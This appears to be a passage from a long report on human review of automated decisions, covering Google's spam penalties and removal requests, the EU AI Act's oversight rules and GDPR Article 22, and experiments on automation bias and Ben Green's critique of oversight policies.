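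The harder decision is how many wrong answers to accept. The people who approve a launch have to weigh the time that correct overviews save against the harm that wrong ones cause. A single error rate is a poor guide to that harm, because a wrong release date for a film does less damage than a wrong dose of a medicine. They also need to compare the overviews with the ordinary results, where people would sometimes find false information too. The accuracy figures from Oumi's test do not include that comparison.

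Google tells users that "AI responses may include mistakes", which leaves the final check to them. The links beside an overview should make this check possible, but they became less useful between the two rounds of the test. The Decoder reports that the linked sources failed to confirm 37% of the correct answers in October and 56% in February. Given the accuracy figures, the share of all answers that were both correct and confirmed by their sources fell from about 54% to 40%, even as the overviews became more accurate.

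## Human decisions about single sites and pages in search

Google's software normally decides where a single page ranks, but Google's staff decide individual cases in two situations. They penalise sites that break Google's spam rules, and in Europe they decide whether to grant people's requests to remove results about themselves. In both situations, a reviewer checks particular pages against a written standard.

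### How a spam case reaches a reviewer

Google defines search spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate its systems into showing content prominently. These range from the old practice of hiding white text on a white background to the newer one of using generative AI to produce many pages of no value to users. Software finds most spam. PPC Land reports that SpamBrain, Google's AI system for detecting spam, began targeting artificial links at scale in December 2022, and describes this as a move toward automating what investigators had done by hand.

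Google's *Why keeping spam out of Search is so important*, an undated post with figures several years old, reports that the company finds more than 25 billion spammy pages a day. Google says its systems recognise most of them automatically and keep them from ranking well. When those systems fail, a reviewer can impose a manual action, which lowers a site's pages in the results or removes them.

Pedro Dias worked on Google's spam team for almost six years until the end of 2011. In an interview that PPC Land summarises, he said junior reviewers worked through a queue of sites that the software could not classify confidently. Senior staff looked for problems themselves, for example in searches that left users dissatisfied, and mapped whole networks of related sites before acting against them. Even when a senior reviewer was confident, a colleague checked the manual action before it took effect.

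Dias recalled sites that looked like spam until a closer look showed that a technical fault had caused the oddities. But because the review queue concentrates on uncertain cases, it misses harmless sites that the software classifies as spam with high confidence.

Search Engine Roundtable, a news site about the search industry, reported that Google manually penalised 500 sites an hour in 2015. That is 12,000 a day, or about 4.4 million a year. Google also mentions millions of notices a year in its undated post. With 25 billion spammy pages a day, 12,000 daily penalties amount to roughly one manual action for every two million pages. This ratio is only a rough guide because the figures come from different years and one action can cover a whole site.

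### Notice and reconsideration

After a manual action, the owner receives a message in Search Console, Google's service for people who run websites. Google's *Manual actions report* shows the kind of violation the reviewer found and the part of the site it affects, such as all the pages in one folder. Searchers see no sign that anything is missing. The owner has to fix every affected page before asking Google to reconsider, because fixing only some of them does not partly restore the site to the results. Most reviews take several days or weeks.

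Google advises site owners who request a review to explain the exact problem, describe their repairs and document the outcome, which assumes that the reviewer was right. Owners can also request a review if they think Google made a mistake, but those who depend on search traffic may find it quicker to delete the disputed pages than to argue. About a week after Google began enforcing a new spam policy in 2024, Search Engine Roundtable reported that Google had already lifted some penalties, after the sites deleted their coupon pages or hid them from search. Reversals like these show that owners complied, so they are poor evidence of how often reviewers are wrong.

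According to Dias, Google could also penalise a repeat offender without notice, by stopping the site's links from helping other sites to rank. The offender would then keep buying or selling worthless links instead of trying a new trick. His inside knowledge dates from 2011, and Google now promises on its help page to notify any site that receives a manual action. If silent penalties still exist, an owner penalised by mistake would not know to contest the penalty.

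Site owners have less recourse when software demotes their site than when a reviewer penalises it. Search Engine Roundtable reported in 2016 that reconsideration requests had never worked for automatic demotions. A manual action comes with a stated reason and a way to object, while an owner whose site drops after an automatic update may have to guess the cause. PPC Land notes that Google completed one such update in March 2026 in only 19.5 hours.

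### What Google does with users' reports

Anyone can report a site to Google as spam. Google (2020) said it received hundreds of reports a day and that many led to manual actions, although these were a small fraction of all manual actions. It announced that it would use reports only to improve its detection software, because fixing a gap in the software usually does more good than penalising one site.

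In April 2026, Google changed its position to say that a report may lead to a manual action, as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026). If it does, Google sends the text of the report to the site's owner word for word but leaves out other details that could identify the sender. Google still says in its spam policies that reports also help to improve automatic detection.

The change makes it more likely that someone who reports a harmful site will see Google act against it. It also gives businesses a reason to report their competitors, though a reviewer still has to find a violation, and an owner who can read the accusation is better able to answer it. The change probably has little effect on the total number of manual actions. Even if 900 reports a day each led to a manual action, they would add only 7.5% to the daily number from 2015.

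### The dispute over site reputation

A newspaper ranks well in search mainly because of its journalism. If it lets another company publish discount codes or casino reviews on its site, those pages may rank well because of the newspaper's reputation. Google calls this site reputation abuse, and the search industry calls it parasite SEO (search engine optimisation). Google announced a policy against it in March 2024. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Will Fight Site Reputation Abuse Spam* (2024), the company planned to enforce the policy through software and manual actions.

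At first, the policy applied to pages that the host site published with little or no involvement. Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) removed that condition in November. Google said that no amount of involvement by the host changed the fact that the content came from a third party, and that it did not simply accept a site's own account of how the content was made. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To Europe* (2025) reported that a wave of manual actions reached European sites in January 2025.

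Publishers replied that Google was punishing ordinary business. News organisations commonly earn money from sponsored sections and from reviews that pay a commission on sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*). A manual action could remove such a section from search almost overnight. ActMeraki, a German media company, complained to the European Commission in April 2025, and other European publisher groups raised similar concerns, according to The Current.

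The Commission opened formal proceedings on 13 November 2025, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments*. It acted under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that places special duties on the largest online platforms. According to Tech Policy Press, the case concerns two of those duties. Google must offer businesses fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory conditions of access to its search engine and must apply such conditions to ranking. JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025) quotes the Commission as saying that the policy appears to affect "a common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise their websites".

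Google's *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* calls the investigation misguided and notes that a German court had dismissed a similar claim. But a company that breaches the Act can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover. By May 2026 Google had offered to change the policy, according to Reuters' *Google offers changes to Search spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine* (2026).

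#### What the reviewer had to judge

The publishers objected to the standard that the reviewers applied and to its consequences. They were not asking for a person to check the software's work, because a person had already done so. Stanciuc writes that publishers complained most loudly about manual actions because each one is a distinct penalty against a named site.

The standard is hard to apply because it depends on why a page is on a site. Reviewers can see a coupon page, but they have to infer whether the publisher put it there to serve readers or to exploit the site's ranking. Google's current guidance gives them four kinds of evidence:

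- whether the design matches the rest of the site
- whether the quality is noticeably different
- whether someone clearly takes responsibility for the content
- whether the same text appears on other sites

None of these settles the question alone, and Google says other evidence may also count.

The guidance describes a publisher that runs a coupon section with a specialist company. They choose the offers together, the publisher accepts editorial responsibility, and readers can easily find the section from the main page. Google says it is unlikely to act against such a section. Outside Europe, it would probably act against an unsigned article about CBD oil that a business publication copied from an online marketplace and did not link to from any of its own sections.

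In November 2024, Google said that the host's involvement made no difference. By autumn 2026, its reviewers mainly had to decide whether the host had contributed enough for the content to count as part of the site. The same coupon section might therefore have received a penalty under the earlier wording but not under the later one. A more attentive reviewer could not have prevented that, because the rule had changed.

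#### Different results inside and outside Europe

Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) announced a compromise on 28 August, two days before it took effect. Manual actions under this policy still demote the affected section for searchers outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Inside the area, Google may instead treat the section as separate from the main site, and its software then gradually learns to rank the section independently. For example, casino pages on a newspaper's site would compete with other casino pages on their own merits.

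Regulators and publishers objected to a human penalty, and the remedy gave the software a larger part in the outcome. The reviewer now decides only whether a section belongs to the main site, and the software decides where it ranks. European publishers may still lose visitors, because a section judged separate can lose the benefit of the main site's reputation.

The Commission and Google describe the result differently. Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier welcoming the "repeal" of a policy that had "unfairly penalised publishers". A Google spokesperson told Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Won't Enforce Its Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions In Europe* (2026) that the company stands by the policy and has changed only its enforcement. heise online's *DMA* reported that the Commission had meant to finish its investigation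 within a year. Regnier said in August that the Commission would now monitor how Google applies the new rules, and Reuters reports neither a formal finding of a breach nor a fine.

The dispute did not establish how many of the penalties were mistakes, but the regional split could help show whether manual actions improve search at all. Researchers could show people in several countries the results from inside and outside Europe for the same queries, without labeling them, and ask which set serves them better.

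Publishers in Europe also gained better ways to object. Google promises to answer their reconsideration requests "within a short timeframe" and with more detailed reasons. Eligible sites can then take a dispute to mediation, though the August announcement does not specify which sites are eligible or who the mediators are. American sites have fewer options. Search Engine Roundtable's *US Court Sides With Google Over Penalizing Web Sites For Spam* (2017) describes a 2017 case in which a federal court held that removing a company's sites from the results was speech protected by the First Amendment.

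### Results about a named person

European law also lets people ask Google to remove results about themselves. This right comes from a case that Mario Costeja González, a Spanish citizen, began in 2010. A search for his name led to two newspaper notices from 1998 about the auction of his property to recover social security debts. He had long since settled the matter. In May 2014, the European Court of Justice ruled in *Google Spain* that a search engine must remove such results if the information is inadequate, irrelevant, no longer relevant or excessive.

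The Court told search engines to weigh a person's rights to privacy and data protection against their own commercial interest and the public's interest in finding the page by searching for that person's name. The person's rights usually prevail, but the public's interest can outweigh them if, for example, the person plays a role in public life. A politician's old fraud conviction may therefore stay in the results even if a private citizen's old debt is removed. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, also protects information necessary for freedom of expression.

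After a removal, the page stays online, and Google can still show it for searches that do not include the person's name. In 2019 the Court ruled that EU law does not require a search engine to remove the result worldwide, so a searcher in Paris may see different results from one in New York, as with the site reputation policy.

Google's staff make the first decision. The requester submits a form that lists the pages and explains the objection, and a trained reviewer weighs the request. In 2022 the Court ruled that people who say a page is false must supply evidence that it is manifestly inaccurate, so Google does not have to investigate the facts. This makes the work manageable, but most of what the reviewer knows is what the requester chose to provide.

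By February 2018, Google had received about 650,000 requests covering roughly 2.4 million pages since the ruling, according to its transparency report, and had removed about 43% of the pages it had assessed. These totals are old and don't measure how often reviewers were right, but they show that reviewers did not simply approve what people asked for.

The law gives Google one month to answer, which it can extend by two months for complex requests. Someone whose request fails can complain to the national data-protection authority or go to court. A complaint or court case can take far longer than the first decision. Costeja González complained to the Spanish authority in March 2010, and the Court ruled more than four years later.

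Two claims in England show how much removal decisions can depend on the details of a case. Two businessmen, known in court as NT1 and NT2, wanted Google to remove search results about their old criminal convictions, and Google refused. In April 2018 a High Court judge ordered Google to remove the results about NT2 but not those about NT1. NT1 had served a prison sentence for conspiring to account falsely. He was still in business and had shown no remorse, so the judge thought the reports remained relevant to people who might deal with him. NT2 had received a six-month sentence for conspiring to intercept communications. He had admitted his guilt and shown remorse, and the judge saw little risk that he would repeat the offence.

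The judge had heard both men testify, whereas a reviewer works from a form. The judge could therefore know much more about their remorse and the risk of repetition, on which the decision depends. The appeal corrected Google's refusal in NT2's case, but only because he could take a large company to court.

Wrongful removals are harder to discover than wrongful refusals. A requester whom Google wrongly turns down can complain. If Google wrongly removes a page, the requester has no reason to object, and searchers cannot object to losing a result they never saw. The publisher may notice but has less at stake than the person named, because the page remains available through other searches. Complaints are therefore a one-sided measure of how well the reviewers decide.

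### How much of search these decisions touch

People can make these decisions because the cases are few and don't need an immediate decision. If a spam review takes five minutes, 143 people working seven hours a day could handle the 12,000 manual actions a day reported for 2015, though reviewing sites that they then clear would take additional time. Removal requests up to February 2018 averaged about 475 a day, which would occupy 68 people at an hour per request. Approving every page of results would take millions of people.

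| | Spam penalties | Removals about a person | Ordinary ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a case | The software's doubts, a reviewer's search or a user's report | A request from the person named | Every search |
| What a person decides | Whether a site breaks the spam policies | Whether privacy outweighs the public's interest | Whether to launch a change to the whole system |
| Time available | Days or weeks for reconsideration | One month, or up to three | Less than half a second per search |
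| What happens while an objection is pending | The penalty stays | The result stays visible | The ranking stays |

Google can tolerate delays, but they can harm the person who objects, because in both kinds of case the existing situation continues until someone at Google decides otherwise. A publisher whose section received a manual action in January 2025 and who did not remove the content could have waited 19 months for the change in European policy.

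At about 13.7 billion searches a day, Google would take one manual action for every 1.1 million searches and receive one removal request for every 29 million. These ratios combine old case numbers with recent search volumes. They also understate each decision's influence, because a manual action on a large newspaper's coupon section, for example, can affect thousands of searches a day until Google lifts it.

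Reviewers can affect many more pages if engineers use their findings to improve the software. Google says its spam reviewers try to understand how a site got past the automatic systems so that those systems can catch similar cases. But a doubtful standard can spread the same way. If reviewers had classed well-edited coupon sections as abuse and engineers had trained software on those decisions, the software might have demoted similar sections that no one had examined.

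Google has limited this kind of spread in Europe. It says that a manual action taken outside Europe under the site reputation policy is not a ranking signal within Europe, and that pages do not rank lower because of an earlier penalty. Outsiders would find this hard to check because a page can drop in the rankings for many other reasons.

Some removals also affect pages that nobody complained about. When Google receives many valid copyright complaints about a site, it can demote the site's other content. It takes similar action after complaints about defamation or counterfeit goods, and against sites that publish personal information and exploit people who want it removed.

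Google's spam policies do not list requests under the *Google Spain* ruling among these signals, with good reason. A newspaper that accurately reported NT2's conviction did nothing wrong, and its article may still be the best result for a search about the crime. The removal decision depended on who he was and how much time had passed. If Google demoted newspapers for such removals, it would penalise those that report most often on the courts.

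## Europe's legal duty of oversight, and experiments on whether reviewers catch errors

Google's staff decide removal requests because European law gives individuals a right to make them. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, instead requires companies to build and run their AI systems so that people can oversee them. This duty, in Article 14, covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk and has not yet taken effect.

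### What Article 14 requires

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
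- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state

Providers have to enable all this only "as appropriate and proportionate", and riskier or more autonomous systems need stronger measures. The list does not require a person to approve each decision, so a system with a human on the loop can comply.

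The list covers most of what Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight. It addresses the overseer's knowledge and power to intervene, and its item on automation bias partly addresses attention. It does not mention the overseer's intentions or workload. Article 14 sets no numerical limit that would stop a company from giving ten analysts a working override and 10,000 cases a day, although a regulator could argue that such oversight is not effective.

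Article 14 requires a human in the loop in only one case, remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. A recital to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator.

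A second verifier helps most if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each misses one false match in five. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss 4% of false matches. But a face that fools one person may well fool another, and both are looking at a match the software has already proposed. If the second verifier misses half of the false matches the first one missed, both will miss 10%.

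The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Yet a false match in these areas can lead to an arrest. The EDPS points out that such harm may occur before anyone intervenes, as when police detain a suspect and release them only after a person has checked the match.

### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

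The European Union's high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for systems in listed areas such as recruitment and policing. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts, it moved the date by one year, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to the regulation, technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

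Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which a later start does not change. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed and do not depend on when the standards appear, so companies should not plan on another extension.

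A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore still be on sale in 2030 without the controls that Article 14 requires. Systems meant for public authorities have their own deadline.

The Omnibus also weakened a related duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now take measures to support it, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Deployers of high-risk systems will still have to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

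### Whether the AI Act covers security tools or search

According to *High-risk AI systems*, by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, an AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, or a safety component of one. Or it can serve a listed purpose in one of eight areas, which include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and the administration of justice. Ranking web pages is not a listed purpose, so an ordinary search engine falls outside Article 14.

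The Act's high-risk list includes critical infrastructure, which cybersecurity helps protect. According to the Austrian regulator RTR, AI in that area is high-risk only if it is a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, on ai-act-law.eu, adds that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components.

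The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page applies this to an AI system that monitors an energy grid's network traffic and alerts security staff to possible intrusions. The system is not high-risk, partly because it operates separately from the equipment that controls the grid. An agent that could isolate that equipment during an attack would be harder to classify, since its mistakes might cut off the power. People could disagree about whether the word "solely" applies to such an agent.

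The Commission's examples are not easy to reconcile. AI that detects anomalies in a grid's operating data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, such as shutdowns, but not if it detects them "so that they are checked by the human operator", because it then only enriches the operator's decision. If a human check takes a system out of the high-risk class, the legal duty to make that check effective no longer applies.

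Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find a similar gap in the Act's general exceptions. A provider can decide for itself that a system in a listed area is not high-risk, for example because the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. No authority checks this decision before the product goes on sale. Yet a person may rely too heavily on a system that only supports their judgement, which is why Article 14 mentions automation bias.

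Some security software could still be high-risk as part of a product. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* describes a document in which the Commission expected AI-based cybersecurity components in internet-connected devices to be high-risk. The Omnibus has since narrowed the definition of a safety component to one that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure endangers them. AI that protects a connected medical device from intruders might still meet that definition. Security software that evaluates employees' behaviour might also be high-risk under the rules on employment.

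In ordinary use, most of the systems in the earlier cases probably fall outside Article 14, including Microsoft's automatic containment, CrowdStrike's detection rules and Google's ranking system.

### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

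According to *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, regulators still treat a decision as "solely" automated if an employee merely clicks "approve", so the rule still applies. They require review by someone with the authority to overrule the decision and enough knowledge to weigh the relevant data. Laux and Ruschemeier, however, consider the exact requirements unclear, and note that an outsider can hardly prove that a person really made a decision.

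The EU's Court of Justice went further in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. It ruled that a score can itself be an automated decision if the final outcome depends decisively on it, even if a bank employee has the formal power to grant the loan. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

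From 2017, for example, police in Durham, England, used an algorithm that classified suspects as having a low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but the EDPS reports that they frequently followed the algorithm. Under the reasoning in the SCHUFA case, the test is how much the score determined the outcome.

Article 22 of the GDPR rarely applies to security and search. Locking an employee out for an hour can be an automated decision about a person, but the effect is probably too small for Article 22 to cover. An automated decision that led directly to someone's dismissal would have a large enough effect. A change in search ranking is usually a decision about pages, and a company that loses visitors has no rights under Article 22 because the GDPR protects only individuals. A self-employed person whose income depends on one website might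 have a better argument.

### Supervising the search engine instead of each result

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online intermediaries, covers users' complaints about an online platform's decision to remove content or restrict its visibility. The platform must decide these complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and not solely by automated means. Online platforms are services that store information for their users and spread it to the public. The Act defines search engines separately, so this duty does not cover them. A site owner who loses visitors after a ranking change therefore cannot use Article 20 to demand a human decision from Google Search.

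The same law also requires very large search engines, including Google's, to assess the risks their services create for society, take measures against those risks and pay for independent audits. The Omnibus makes these assessments and audits the starting point for examining any AI system that is part of such a search engine. Google's AI Overviews appear to fit that description. The auditors examine how the company manages its system, but nobody has to approve individual answers.

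In October 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the CMA to impose specific rules on the company. In January 2026 the CMA consulted on a proposed fair-ranking requirement. Google would have to rank results fairly, including in its AI features, demonstrate that it does so, and give businesses an effective way to raise problems. The proposal is closer to the EU's Digital Markets Act, under which the Commission investigated Google's spam penalties, than to Article 14.

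| Rule | Security software | Search ranking |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Generally no, if intended solely for cybersecurity | No, because ranking is not a listed purpose |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only for automated decisions that significantly affect a person | Rarely |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Only for a platform's decisions about its users' content | No, because it binds platforms |
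| Digital Services Act, risk assessments and audits | Only as part of a very large platform or search engine | Yes, for very large search engines |
| CMA's proposed fair-ranking requirement | No | Yes, for Google in the UK |

Audits and fairness duties suit ranking better than individual approval because there are too many searches for people to approve each result. Both are weakened, however, because most of the evidence belongs to the company under examination. An auditor who sees only average results could miss the same rare faults and damaged sites that Google's own tests miss.

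### Whether a duty to be aware of bias can be enforced

Where Article 14 applies, its rule on automation bias will be hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier believe it is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and the drafting history does not explain why it names only this one. People can also distrust a good algorithm too much, which researchers call algorithm aversion. A provider that guards only against automation bias might design warnings that lead reviewers to reject correct results.

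The duty also falls too heavily on providers. They control the design of the screen and the instructions, but deployers control workload, training and working conditions, which also contribute to automation bias. Article 14 explicitly requires only providers to enable overseers to be aware of this bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think that the deployer's duty to choose competent overseers can be read to include such awareness, but no court has settled the point.

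Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider cannot comply with Article 14 just by adding a line to the manual that says people tend to trust machines too much, because the article requires oversight to be effective and a warning that changes nothing does not meet that requirement. They would treat actual automation bias among the reviewers as evidence that the provider or deployer had failed.

Somebody would then have to prove that automation bias had occurred, and a single wrong decision rarely shows that. In Bono's phishing experiment, analysts missed 46% of the attacks that the AI had wrongly cleared, compared with 17% when they didn't see its verdict. So up to 17 of every 46 misses might have happened anyway, and the verdict caused at least the other 29 (63%), but nobody can tell which ones. A court would not have even that percentage without an experiment on the same task.

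Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses who examine the working conditions and the records. For example, if time stamps show that a reviewer approved each case within three seconds, an expert could reasonably doubt that the reviewer read the cases.

It can also be unclear what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system whose provider promises that it will select minority groups at no less than 80% of the most successful group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system chooses four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the provider's rule, but choosing one more woman would have made the rates equal. A reviewer could reasonably consider the outcome fair, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on a fixed percentage.

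*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) raises the same problem for the whole article. Regulators have no clear standard for when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system well enough. Inspectors could easily confirm that a stop button exists, but they would need a test to find out whether people press it at the right time.

### What experiments show about reviewers

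European Commission researchers studied whether human oversight prevents discrimination. They had personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (1,400 in all, according to the EDPS) make hiring and lending decisions. Some saw recommendations from a fair AI system, designed to reduce bias, some from an unfair one without that design, and others decided without AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that reviewers were as likely to follow the unfair system as the fair one.

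The fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions, but the professionals' own prejudices still influenced them. In interviews and workshops, participants often put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Their intentions therefore mattered as well as their ability to notice a problem, which supports Sterz and colleagues' fourth condition.

This is good evidence about working professionals, but it concerns a fault that is particularly hard to see. A recruiter looking at one rejected candidate cannot tell whether the system rejects too many women, because the pattern appears only across many decisions. The result does not show that the same people would miss a factual error, such as a wrong qualification on a candidate's record.

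An earlier experiment tested whether people improve an algorithm's estimates. In autumn 2021, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova asked 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, to predict how well other people had done in a mathematics test. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* reports that participants read a short profile of each person and could choose advice from a statistical model or from other people. The two sources gave almost identical estimates, with an average error of 15 to 20 percentiles.

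When participants had to accept the algorithm's advice unchanged, they chose to use it 66% of the time. That share rose by 7 percentage points when they could adjust the advice, and they felt more confident in the results. But their adjustments made the estimates less accurate. They were also less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small errors, and when they did, they tended to make smaller changes.

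The students had little chance to do better because they were not experts and, unlike Banstola and colleagues' analysts, had no local knowledge to add. The experiment is stronger evidence that being able to override an algorithm makes people more comfortable with it, which could increase the use of bad systems as well as good ones.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from following wrong AI suggestions. The EDPS describes a 2023 study of 27 radiologists who each read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. According to the published results, inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

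Explanations can also mislead reviewers. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, also cited by the EDPS, accuracy fell when wrong recommendations came with simple explanations. A short explanation may make an answer seem trustworthy without giving the reader a way to check it. The screenshots that helped Banstola and colleagues' analysts, by contrast, showed the evidence itself.

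### Where people added accuracy

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, is the broadest comparison. It combines the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. The shortfall was fairly small, about 0.23 standard deviations. Teams did worse when the task was to make a decision and better when it was to create something, such as a text.

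Teams of people and AI tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. In one experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. People who knew more about the task seem to have been better at judging when to trust the AI.

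AI models have improved greatly since those experiments, so ordinary reviewers probably start with an advantage in fewer tasks. The most relevant newer experiments support this, since most of Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands that its classifier would have blocked. But the averages in the meta-analysis provide little evidence about rare, severe errors, which are often the reason for having a reviewer.

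A short calculation shows what a reviewer has to achieve. Let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. Review raises accuracy when *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*, which means when

*e* > *w* / (*c* + *w*)

In Bono's experiment, analysts overturned 54% of the AI's false "not malicious" verdicts and 14% of its correct ones. At those rates, reviewing such verdicts improves accuracy only if more than about 21% of them are wrong. If the AI improves enough to bring its error rate below that level, the same review would reduce accuracy.

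Accuracy, however, gives every mistake the same weight. If missing an attack does 50 times as much harm as wrongly flagging a harmless email, review is worthwhile once about 0.5% of the "not malicious" verdicts are wrong, ignoring the analysts' time and assuming they stay as alert when errors are rare. A reviewer can therefore lower the number of correct decisions and still reduce harm, which is the purpose of oversight under Article 14.

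### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. He cites evidence that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. He argues that the policies still make it acceptable to use algorithms that would otherwise seem too unreliable or unfair, because a person is supposed to catch the mistakes.

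IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports that it suggested unsafe or incorrect treatments in a number of cases and that its providers relied on doctors to catch the errors. Many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge its recommendations. The EDPS warns that an organisation may test a system less thoroughly if it expects human checks to make up for its defects.

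Green also argues that oversight shifts blame from the agencies and vendors that chose the system to the person who operates it. Investigators faulted both the driver and the company for the fatal Uber crash in Arizona, but prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and present evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public or its representatives could then review and reject the proposal. Without evidence that reviewers can catch the system's errors, the agency could not rely on them to make the system acceptable.

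### Replies to Green

Supporters of oversight rules reply that someone must answer for a decision. A named official can give reasons and appear before a court, which software cannot do. This is a good argument for identifying who is responsible, but that person need not be the reviewer. The AI Act places its legal duties on providers and deployers, which partly addresses Green's worry about blame, although an employer may still discipline a reviewer who missed an error.

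A better reply is that people need a way to contest decisions. Someone who appeals against a refused loan points the reviewer to a particular case, so the reviewer does not have to find one error among thousands of routine decisions. The applicant can also supply facts that the system never had, as NT2 did when he testified before the English judge. Green's evidence is about people who monitor software, so it counts less against this kind of review. But appeals help only those who know about a decision and have the means to challenge it.

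Others argue that better training and design can make reviewers effective. The EU Policy Lab recommends clear guidance on when to override an AI system, and feedback that shows decision-makers their own performance and possible biases. The EDPS adds that reviewers need enough time and must not fear punishment for overruling the system. These measures are reasonable, but each needs to be tested separately, because the experiment with antidepressants shows that a feature that looks helpful can make decisions worse.

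The World Economic Forum article also proposes that the rules require a "demonstrated ability to override the system", which brings the replies close to Green's own proposal. Before deploying a system, an organisation could test its reviewers with planted errors, as Reid and colleagues advise. If reviewers caught 46 of 100 errors, their true detection rate would probably lie between 36% and 56%. The organisation could also count how many correct outputs the reviewers changed, and compare the overall result with that of the system working alone.

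Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the "gold standard", but they doubt that lawmakers would require anything so expensive for every high-risk system. They propose a cheaper checklist of the bias's causes and remedies, as verified by psychologists. They would include it in the technical standards for the AI Act, along with a duty to keep up with current research. Companies would then have to take account of new experiments even if lawmakers had not amended Article 14.
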